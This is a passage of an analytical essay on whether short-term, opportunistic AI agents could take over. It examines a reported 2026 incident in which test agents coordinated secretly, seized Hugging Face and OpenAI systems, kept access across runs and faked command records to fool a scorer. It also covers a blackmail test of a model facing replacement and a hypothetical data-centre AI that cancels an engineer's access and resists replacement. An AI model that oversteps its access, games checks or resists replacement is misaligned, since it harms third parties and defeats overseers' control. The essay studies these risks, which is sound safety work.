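That belief greatly affects how much an agent must care about others to volunteer. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 other agents, or three extra passes on average. If the volunteer gives up a 2% chance of passing its own task, very weak concern for others would be enough: it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.7% of its own (0.02/3). If it gives up a 50% chance, that threshold rises to about 17%.

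The agent that invented the reporting scripts behaved in much this way. When its turn came, it estimated the risk of ruining its task at more than 10%, decided that the others would learn too little, and removed its script. Pressure also played a part. One agent that had promised to crash its program asked for two more hours. A coordinator told it that the result would save hundreds of others, and it appears to have gone ahead.

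None of the agents reported another to a human, and METR found only three to six cases in all its transcripts where an agent considered doing so. Redwood Research had predicted that a reward-seeking copy would report another copy's misconduct if that earned it a better score. Nobody offered these agents a better score for reporting, so the incident doesn't refute the prediction, but developers probably can't count on such reports without offering an incentive.

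### Signs of opportunism and signs of planning

The agents found several openings by chance. They were looking for ways around impossible tasks when they found the message board, and the first Hugging Face credentials were ones strangers had left exposed. When a better route into Hugging Face appeared, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and used it.

The agents also gave little thought to what people might do next. METR describes their attempts to avoid security checks as "fairly myopic", because they mostly dealt with whatever blocked the next move. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they did not seem to think "even one or two steps ahead" about how humans would react. A schemer with the same access would presumably have tried to stay unnoticed.

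Yet the agents planned a great deal in other respects. About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 started the board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second divided the work among hundreds of others. While active, the second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. The agents reserved shared resources, vetoed one another's proposals and, after one accidentally impersonated another, began signing important messages cryptographically.

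One project required a combination of steps that a greedy agent would miss. The agents built altered versions of the programs they had to attack, to make impossible tasks possible. They put these versions into storage and then looked for a way to make OpenAI's system load them. Like the encrypted archive and its key, neither the altered programs nor a forced reload was of much use alone. The agents worked on the project for days without any immediate benefit, though METR had not seen it succeed by 13 July.

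Agents also refused immediate gains to protect later steps, which is even better evidence of planning. The correct answer to each task was available on request, but agents warned newcomers not to look at it because seeing it might disqualify them later. In another case, an agent considered keeping a method off the board until it had read the files it wanted, in case wider use led someone to fix the flaw.

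But refusals can have other causes. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to private data, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). A third agent decided that the attack on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. These agents showed the scruples that Thorstad said the power-seeking theorems leave out, though METR found that such scruples rarely limited what the agents did.

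The agents' attempts at concealment also took planning. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain false records that show an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases that METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer. They seldom reasoned about deceiving people. In the clearest exceptions, they gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they had submitted to Hugging Face.

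The agents resembled the system that makes a detailed plan to move a database by midnight. They planned over several days to pass a test, and gained power over other people's computers along the way. METR reported no sign of a long-term plan to control OpenAI or anyone else. The incident is therefore evidence that agents can gain power opportunistically, but not that agents with short-term aims won't plan.

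Those aims may become longer-term. Cotra estimates that a typical attempt to cheat a year earlier took minutes, and that the most ambitious cases in METR's report on early 2026 took hours. The July projects ran for about five days, and some might have taken weeks to finish. If this trend continues, fewer systems will fit the strong version of the opportunist claim, in which a system has no distant aim.

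Cotra also thinks the agents could have planned further ahead. They chose their projects after reading that a scorer would inspect their transcripts. If they had read that people would inspect them, she expects they would have made similarly elaborate plans to deceive people, perhaps by watching staff messages for signs of suspicion. The same models give users advice about relationships, so they can reason about people when they need to. Her prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the main model, which OpenAI has withdrawn.

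Some of the behaviour may also have come from training. OpenAI found that agents' probing of forbidden infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs behind the main model. Both had sometimes earned reward. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this spread to unofficial channels. An agent could therefore have looked for a message board out of habit, without working out what it would gain. Cotra accepts that habit explains parts of the incident, but she doesn't think it explains the whole, because training had never rewarded the full sequence of steps.

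### Access that outlasted the agents

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the software store that anyone could read. It included a signing key and the code to use it, which the new agents used to regain administrator control of the store. They then gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. On Cotra's reading of OpenAI's account, they also loaded altered programs into the test, which would have completed the project the earlier agents had begun.

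An agent lost everything when its run ended, but an agent that started a week later could still use its discoveries. In the accumulation model, the loss rate *d* was therefore lower for the group than for any single agent. Agents often shared files deliberately, but nothing suggests that anyone planned for those particular agents to find that particular key.

The agents on 19 July acted so conspicuously that they set off an alert. Early the next day, OpenAI staff removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 collections of files that agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving that family of models, except for one little-used version that it found and stopped on 29 July.

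The earlier responses had been much narrower. The test continued after the alert on 27 June, and OpenAI repaired the store and restarted testing within days of the crash on 4 July. People respond this way when they treat each capture as an isolated fault, and these responses gave the agents several more chances. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

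### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI let the outside researchers into its offices for six days in total, and agreed with them on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the events of 19 July. OpenAI's account is the main source for those events, and METR did not check it.

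OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. METR says that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. The researchers could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not repeat the test with tasks that were possible to complete, or with human reviewers instead of a scorer, to see whether either change affected the agents' behavior.

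They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR warns that the model's selection of examples may make the agents look better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

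After two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the activity related to the attack. They discovered the false records and worked out how the large projects fitted together only after OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. If they had stopped after the second visit, they would have missed much of the evidence of planning.

### Cotra's estimate

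After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Platformer reported. She was comparing the agents' motives and achievements with those in the cheating incidents about six months earlier, not estimating the probability of a takeover. She saw a large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that they will probably be able to set one up by about the end of February 2027. She argues that they could then come to control the company and its future models.

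Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, shares much of this concern in *Import AI 471*. The agents' cooperation worried Clark most, because people find it very hard to coordinate this way and AI systems also move much faster. But the agents did not always coordinate well. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when none replied. Others announced patterns in the system's restarts that turned out not to exist. By 13 July, after days of trying, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

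The estimate that agents got more than halfway to a takeover is also weak evidence that they will go the rest of the way, because the later steps may be much harder than the earlier ones. In the accumulation model, a system whose holdings level off at 30 gets more than halfway to a line at 50 but never crosses it. The agents in July defeated the security of two companies that did not yet know what they were facing, without having to overcome people who knew about them and were determined to stop them.

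OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The company had also switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot, but it is less reassuring about Cotra's scenario, which begins inside an AI company, because researchers there often run new models without those safeguards.

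Other sceptics wrote before METR published its findings. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, distinguished what the models did from what the systems around them allowed, and argued that 17,600 recorded actions "do not make a rogue AI". *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argued that little about the attack was new. Dubach's distinction still matters, because exposed credentials and shared storage made the attack much easier. The second argument is weaker now that the cooperation is known to have involved more than the handful of agents Cotra herself had expected to find.

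Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether any agents kept a foothold after 13 July. Patel wrote that the public evidence was consistent with a lasting rogue deployment but doubted that one existed, because its effects would be visible by now. That inference is reasonable for agents as conspicuous as these, but it would not apply to agents that had learned to hide their activity.

### A test with a planted opening

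Controlled tests avoid some of these uncertainties because researchers choose the opening and can repeat the test. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In a version where the replacement was more capable and shared the model's values, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs.

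Anthropic called this "opportunistic blackmail", and the model had indeed done nothing to obtain the secret. But Anthropic had instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, so the test is poor evidence about systems that care only about the present. Anthropic also designed the scenario to leave the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to the people in charge. The test shows that a model can recognise and use an opening it did not create, but 84% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary work.

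### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for steps 1 and 2. Agents with short tasks wanted more access, found openings and used them, even when they recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the more time they had for a task. This supports the earlier point that more routes to power become worth trying when a system has more time. However, most agents in the test never found the board, and most of those that did had tasks they could not complete honestly. How often agents would do this in ordinary work is uncertain.

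The evidence partly supports step 3. The signing key lasted long enough for other agents to use it, and each new form of access helped agents gain more. But these gains lasted only days or weeks, and people removed them quickly once they understood what had happened.

The incident did not come close to step 4. The agents never controlled anything that people could not take back, and Hugging Face and OpenAI shut them out and rebuilt the affected systems.

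There is little evidence about step 5, and it is mixed. Patel pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents had set up programs on 11 of Hugging Face's machines that would restart after deletion, so the company had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. That was a real defence against an obvious threat. But when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, several of them only noted that their credentials no longer worked. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

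## Whether long-range planning gives an advantage

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but not to do much better than people at strategies that take years to work. This challenges the standard picture of takeover, which assumes that an AI system that looks far ahead will outmanoeuvre people. If Barak and Edelman are right, schemers lose much of their supposed advantage, but opportunists might not, because they don't rely on long-term strategies.

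### The argument from unpredictability

Barak and Edelman call takeover "loss of control". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Loss of control requires a powerful AI with long-term goals, meaning goals that take planning on the scale of conquering the world.
2. This AI must outmatch the people of the future, who will have powerful AI systems with short-term goals to help them.
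3. The world is so unpredictable that superior analysis is worth less the further ahead anyone tries to look.
4. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have no decisive edge over people with short-term AI.

They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a chess game, a bridge design or a program that has to meet a specification. They accept for the sake of argument that somebody could build an AI with long-term goals, but dispute that it would be superior.

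Weather forecasting illustrates the third premise. Detailed models beat simple ones for a few days, but further ahead they all fall back on what is normal for the season. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. A forecaster whose measurements are 1,000 times as precise as a rival's can forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to be similarly unpredictable, since they involve many people who are hard to predict individually.

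They also think long-term strategy is hard to learn. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long sequence of steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about 0.004% get through 1,000.

Predicting events slightly further ahead than a rival can still be decisive. One reader of the essay pointed out that an army could gain a major advantage by predicting the weather one day further ahead than its enemy. In the forecasting example, an extra 20 days of foresight would hardly help with a ten-year plan but could be very valuable to an agent that acts within those 20 days.

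### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways of running a company. In one, an AI adviser suggests decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how each would improve something people can measure. People make the final choice. In the other, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after considering thousands of possible replies. The company would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt a sensible board would accept one.

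They support this with data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
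| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

The table is weak evidence for their conclusion. The chief executives of larger companies score higher, as one would expect if intelligence helped. Moderate averages are also compatible with intelligence helping at every level, because companies select for other traits too. Suppose success depended equally on twenty independent traits, including intelligence, and companies picked the best person in every 10,000. Their chief executives would average only about 0.9 standard deviations above the population mean in intelligence, close to the Swedish figure. Human scores also don't show what a system far outside the human range could do. Edelman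 later agreed that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

The roles of adviser and chief executive may also be hard to separate. Another reader estimated that the head of Amazon could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in tens of millions of times as much of the company's data. If a person still combines the advisers' reports into a strategy, an AI that could read everything might do it better. If the advisers' analysis already determines the strategy, the person in charge is unnecessary, and the short-term advisers together are in effect a long-term planner.

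### How the opportunist turns the argument round

If elaborate long-term plans are worth little, a capable AI has no reason to rely on them. A comment on the essay argued that it would instead use simple, short-term plans in areas where it excels, such as breaking into computer networks and copying itself onto as many machines as possible. Barak and Edelman would have trouble dismissing this argument, since they list hacking among the fields where they expect AI to surpass people.

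The AI in that comment goes on to design new technology, find gullible people to build it, and kill everyone. It has a distant aim and an ordered series of steps, so it is a planner, though its plan is simple. But its first step, breaking into those networks, doesn't depend on the later ones. An agent that only wanted more computing capacity for today's job could have the same reason to break in.

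A second comment comes closer to the opportunist argument. It describes a system that aims only for a good score in its current episode and accumulates resources by ordinary means. If it one day found that it could take control of the computers it runs on and set the score itself, it would do so, even though it had never prepared for the opportunity. The same commenter suggested that a system with a distant goal might respond to an unpredictable world by gathering resources in general instead of following a particular plan.

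This leaves Barak and Edelman's first premise in doubt. In the opportunist account, nobody has the goal of taking over the world, so the account can stand even though they may be right that short-term systems cannot, by design, have that goal. Barak also conceded in the discussion that "greedy" or simple rules can do better than very complex ones in a chaotic world. An early draft of the essay mentioned that some of the longest-surviving species, such as cockroaches and crocodiles, are simple, though Edelman didn't like the example.

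Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected to the third premise. Chaotic systems become unpredictable in the long run when they settle into a stable pattern of fluctuations, as the weather does around the seasonal average. But resources and technology have kept growing for a long time and are still far from any physical limit. An agent can therefore plan to have more of them in 50 years without predicting what will happen in between.

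Barak replied that a simple rule is enough to capture the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise that no analysis can remove. Kosoy answered that different processes unfold at different speeds, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what it should do now.

An opportunist could succeed under either position. If Barak is right, "acquire more resources" may be about as good as any long-range strategy, and an agent can follow that rule without a plan. If Kosoy is right, planning can improve on the rule, but early gains still compound. Suppose an AI and a group of people start with equal holdings, and the AI's grow by 10% per round while the people's grow by 5%. After about 50 rounds the AI has ten times as much as they do, and it did not have to foresee this. But people and companies can follow the same rule, so the opportunist needs some reason to grow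 faster than they do.

### Whether defenders can cancel the advantage

Superior hacking is one possible reason, but under the second premise people could have excellent AI hackers too. Barak expects attackers and defenders to keep trying to outdo each other as they do now, with AI strengthening both sides and not necessarily favouring either. Barak and Edelman also hope AI will help people build many more systems with mathematical proofs of security.

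However, an attacker and a defender with equally good tools may not have equal chances of success. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and each side is equally likely to find each one first. The defender has only a 0.1% chance of finding all ten first (0.5¹⁰), and the attacker may need only one. But if the defender can search before releasing the program and has a 99% chance of finding each flaw, the chance that none remains is about 90%. Using defensive AI early and acting on what it finds therefore matters more than having good defensive AI. Many openings, such as the exposed credentials that agents found in July 2026, do not take superhuman skill to close.

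Kosoy also raised the problem that people may struggle to tell a short-term AI exactly what to defend. A security proof covers only the system as described in the proof, so an attacker might exploit a hardware fault that the description left out. It is even harder to specify what would make a laboratory safe against every biological threat.

The defenders' AI also has to be on their side. One commenter on the essay warned that if alignment problems are widespread, the systems people rely on to contain other AIs could join those AIs instead. The commenter later wrote that defenders might eventually win in cybersecurity, even against much more capable attackers, but feared that other targets would be harder to protect. Barak answered that most useful AI will have short-term goals by default, but this is less comforting if systems with short-term goals can be opportunists. An AI guard whose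 only goal is a high score today might ignore an intrusion, or take part in one, if that improved its score.

Another suggestion in the discussion was that the measures that restrain ambitious people, such as coordination and mutual deterrence, could restrain AI systems of similar ability. This is more convincing for systems that plan ahead, because the threat of retaliation next month wouldn't deter a system that doesn't care about next month.

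### Whether AI systems can hold a course

Even a good long-range plan is useless to a system that cannot stick to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. The researchers then calculated "error-incoherence", the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, for example:

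| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 open models. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety topics such as survival and shutdown. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula. In every setting, failures became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time.

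Longer reasoning might be a sign of harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were less consistent with one another than shorter ones but were about equally accurate.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their failures on easy questions became more consistent, while their failures on the hardest ones stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

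Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an irreversible action such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

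### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the study's definition of incoherence is far from the ordinary meaning. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as almost completely incoherent, even if it rarely made mistakes. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

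The researcher also acknowledged that the study did not examine whether a model's mistakes within a single run are consistent with one another. For a planner, consistency within a run matters more than consistency across runs. Suppose an agent adopts a different bad goal each time it starts but pursues it steadily for a week. Its errors would look random across runs, yet any one of those runs could be dangerous.

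Some variation is also a sign of skill. A commenter noted that the best strategy in many games is partly random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. An opportunist's actions might also vary because it finds different opportunities, such as a password to copy in one run and a forgotten server to use in the next. The measure could count this as inconsistency even though the agent had the same goal both times.

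The extra scatter in longer attempts has another possible explanation. On some questions, a long argument may be able to make more answers plausible than a short one can. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and would be weak evidence about how well models stay on course.

A defender of the study reasonably argued that if AI systems were becoming very good at pursuing goals while often acquiring the wrong ones, their mistakes should be consistent. Inconsistent mistakes are therefore some evidence against that fear. This evidence is limited because the study tested models from mid-2025 on tasks with known right answers, and a scheming AI trying to look trustworthy would aim to answer such questions correctly.

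### Longer work, weaker judgement

Newer models can complete much longer tasks. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

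In November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks that take a person a year, or about 50 working weeks, in another 20 months.

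This makes it hard to argue that AI systems inevitably lose their way on long tasks. It doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more scattered. A one-week horizon means that an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take humans a week, though the agent may finish them much faster. It therefore doesn't show that the agent can work reliably for a week.

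The estimates for long tasks are uncertain too. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not mean each doubling is the same improvement in ability.

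Progress has been weaker on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to appear. This fits Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be most useful where people can evaluate each piece of work on its own.

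The gap matters more for a planner than for an opportunist. A planner has to judge whether a move today will help in five years, and gets little feedback on such judgements. An opportunist that tries a password finds out immediately whether it works.

### Which account the evidence weakens

Unreliable execution hurts a long plan more than it hurts a series of separate attempts. If all ten stages of a plan must work and each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds only 35% of the time. An agent that tries for ten unrelated gains with the same odds gets nine of them on average. If the planner can retry each failed stage once, its overall chance rises to 90%, but it can't retry if the first failure exposes it.

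Inconsistency between runs is a particular problem for a plan that many short-lived copies have to carry out. If each of 100 copies has a 95% chance of continuing the plan, the chance that they all do is less than 1%. Opportunism doesn't need this continuity. Even if only one run in 100,000 is inclined to try to gain lasting access, about ten runs will try each day in a system with a million runs a day.

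Unpredictability also hurts mainly the planner, but it affects some opportunists. An agent that looks one step ahead but relies on learned scores for distant positions still depends on forecasts, and those scores will be poor in a chaotic world. An agent that takes only gains it can use immediately avoids this problem.

Strong, trustworthy defences weaken an opportunistic AI most, because they block the short actions it depends on. They also hinder an AI that plans far ahead, though a planner can wait for a lapse or gradually win the defenders' trust. Erratic behaviour can hurt either kind of system by warning people early, if they respond.

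The growth in time horizons makes planned takeover more plausible. It also weakens the opportunist claim for systems that have a distant aim but no plan, since a system that can reliably do a year's work has less reason to leave such an aim to chance. It does not directly weaken the claim for systems that care only about today's task, because they have no use for a plan whose benefits come next year.

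## Whether power can be kept without planning ahead

An AI system that cares only about today's task might gain power without a plan, but step 5 of the opportunist argument requires it to keep that power. This takes consolidation, which means turning a temporary advantage into power that lasts despite attempts to reverse it. An agent that controls a company's servers for a week and then loses them has not taken over, because a takeover is something humans cannot reverse.

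Carlsmith concedes that "not all takeover scenarios start with AI systems specifically aiming at takeover". A system might begin by wanting slightly more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, and he notes that much human power-seeking is like this. But he expects that at some point the AIs will be "aiming at takeover directly", and adds that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing. The best reason to agree with him is that keeping power takes a lot of work.

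### The work of keeping power

An AI system that held something people wanted back would have to do at least four things to keep it. It would have to stop people from shutting it down, retraining it or cutting off its access. It would need electricity and hardware, including replacements for chips that wear out. It would have to deal with rivals, including human organisations and other AI systems. It would also have to control its successors, because developers replace their models often and a new model with different aims could undo the old one's gains.

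Much of this work requires giving something up now for a later benefit. Hidden copies on distant servers and spare chips don't help with today's task. A greedy system would refuse such a sacrifice even if it were the only way to save its position, just as it would refuse Barak and Edelman's queen sacrifice.

Suppose a system earns one point on each day that it holds its position, and people will take the position away *L* days from now unless it acts today. With a daily discount factor of *γ*, the points it stands to lose are worth

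*γ*^*L* + *γ*^(*L*+1) + … = *γ*^*L*/(1 − *γ*),

which is the most it would pay today to prevent the loss.

| When the loss would come | Most it would pay if *γ* = 0.5 | If *γ* = 0.9 | If *γ* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 day | 1 point | 9 points | 99 points |
| In 10 days | 0.002 points | 3.5 points | 90 points |
| In 30 days | almost nothing | 0.4 points | 74 points |
| In a year | almost nothing | almost nothing | 2.6 points |

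A system with a daily discount factor of 0.5 would give up a day's work to avoid losing its position tomorrow, but less than three minutes' work to avoid losing it in ten days.

To keep power, an AI system also has to defeat every attempt to take it back. If people have a 1% chance of regaining control each month, the system has only a 30% chance of lasting ten years, and it is certain to lose eventually. An intruder who needs only one success has a great advantage over the people guarding a network, and people trying to regain control have the same advantage over the AI system.

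An AI that has taken power can expect to keep it for good only if people's chance of regaining control keeps shrinking. If that chance starts at 10% a month and halves every month, the AI has about an 81% chance of never losing control. Consolidating power means reducing people's chance of regaining control. An AI that plans ahead would work on this from the first day, while an opportunistic one would do so only by accident.

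A system with short-term aims may have no reason to keep the power it has seized. Sam Marks, a commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay, imagined a system that takes control of its own computers, without preparation, to set its own score. Edelman asked why it would not plan for this earlier, if its predictions were good enough to show that disempowering people would be useful. Marks answered that the system's only aim concerns a number in the computer's memory during the current episode, so it has no reason to get people to change that number later. This explains how a seizure could happen without a plan, but it also supports the critics of step 5, because none of the system's aims depend on who controls the computers after the episode ends.

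### A data centre in a blackout

Suppose a storm cuts off a region's electricity for four days. A company gives the AI system that runs its data centre emergency authority over power, computing jobs and staff access. The centre has enough diesel for two days at full load, and a delivery takes 36 hours. At every moment, the system acts only to maximize the number of jobs it will finish in the next 24 hours.

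On day 1, the system runs everything at full load. It takes over some servers that the company had reserved for a hospital's records, because they let it finish more jobs. In the afternoon an engineer tries to switch off half the machines to save fuel, and the system cancels her access because the shutdown would reduce the number of jobs it finishes that day. Ordering diesel would take only a few minutes, but the system doesn't do it because the fuel would arrive after the period it plans for. A system aiming to keep the data centre would have ordered diesel at once and run at half load to make the fuel last until the electricity came back.

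On day 2, the tank holds 24 hours of fuel or less, so the system starts trying to avoid running out. It would now trade a lot of work for same-day diesel, but no supplier can deliver that quickly. At midnight the machines stop, and the engineer walks in and takes back control.

In another version of the story, the company orders the diesel itself on day 1 because its customers need the service. The system still controls the data centre when the electricity returns, and by day 30 nobody has withdrawn its emergency authority. The company has moved its payroll there because the centre kept running during the storm. On the morning of day 30, managers announce that a new model will replace the system on day 35. The system reads the announcement and carries on working, because day 35 is too far away to affect its decisions.

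The old system starts to resist on day 34. One day may be enough to block the replacement if the new model has to run in this data centre and only the old system can let it in. It is not enough if the engineers have installed the new model at another site and can cut the power by hand. A system that planned ahead would have spent the month copying itself to other sites and making itself hard to replace.

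### Aims that lengthen

The system might not stay short-sighted for thirty days. Redwood Research argues that short-term aims can give way to ambitious ones while a system is in use, so developers should not assume that the motives they found at the start will last. An agent with a very large task may treat it as permission to have large effects on the world. An agent that hides a mistake may then have to hide the cover-up, and each further cover-up makes being discovered worse for it. A system that learned to seek reward may realise that nobody is giving out rewards any more and have to find something else to pursue, with unpredictable results.

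A rogue deployment makes an agent more likely to start planning ahead. According to Redwood Research, the agent faces roughly two futures. Either people eventually find the deployment, or someone keeps them from finding it in time to correct it. An agent that starts to compare these futures is thinking beyond its current task.

Only one copy of the AI might need to develop a long-term goal. That copy would have a reason to recruit others through memory files, messages or shared code, while a copy that cares only about its current reward has little reason to protect or spread its own aims. Redwood Research cites the chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X after the trait spread from one exchange to others. This precedent is limited because a nickname is much easier to pass on than a long-range plan.

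Whether an aim spreads depends on how many copies each affected copy recruits before people stop it. If the average is 0.8, a chain starting with one copy reaches about five in total on average, then dies out. If the average is 1.2, most chains still die out early, but about three in ten keep growing until something else limits them. Redwood Research proposes a test that could help measure this, in which testers control a small fraction of an AI's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere. It also recommends limiting channels that people cannot read and checking systems' motives throughout deployment. For now, it considers this kind of spread unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though more likely to do so than the other direct routes from AIs working inside a company.

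Training can lengthen aims too. In *Mechanism 1*, a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a company that trains an AI to write software. Judging the code by reading it is safer, but judging it by results, such as what users report in the first hour, probably works better. Results also reward an AI that fakes the reports. Suppose the company discovers the fakes weeks later and trains the AI not to repeat them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn not to tamper in any way that people would catch later. In the second case, the company has given long-term goals to a system that it wanted only for short tasks. (Edelman asked whether this was the scenario of Christiano's earlier *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.)

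How far ahead the new aims extend would depend on how long people wait before checking. If the company checks for tampering after a week, it rewards systems that can hide it for a week, and if it then adds a yearly audit, it rewards those that can hide it for a year. Christiano warns that a developer who keeps training away every failure it can correct may be left only with failures it cannot correct. The same selection could happen even without training on the failures, because a company that discards the impatient systems it catches is left with the patient ones.

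Cotra drew a similar distinction in a 2022 appendix for the blog Cold Takes. In it, an imaginary AI called Alex could exploit people in ways that would shock them if they found out, and it knows that discovery might later bring a large penalty or retraining. Alex may exploit them anyway if it cares about short-term reward, but it may hold back if it cares about something longer-term.

Edelman objected that companies would have to ignore the problem. Hiding every trace of tampering is hard even for a superhuman system, and a company that used such an AI would suffer much as it would from employing a dishonest accountant. Climate change is different because the costs fall mostly on people other than the polluters. Christiano agreed that the tampering would probably annoy companies and cost them money, but thought they would respond by quickly training it away without solving the underlying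 problem. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each treatment makes sense by itself.

Christiano guessed that there was a 40% chance of serious tampering problems if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022. That figure doesn't cover how often the fix would produce long-term goals, and the July 2026 agents are better evidence for the tampering than for a shift to longer-term goals.

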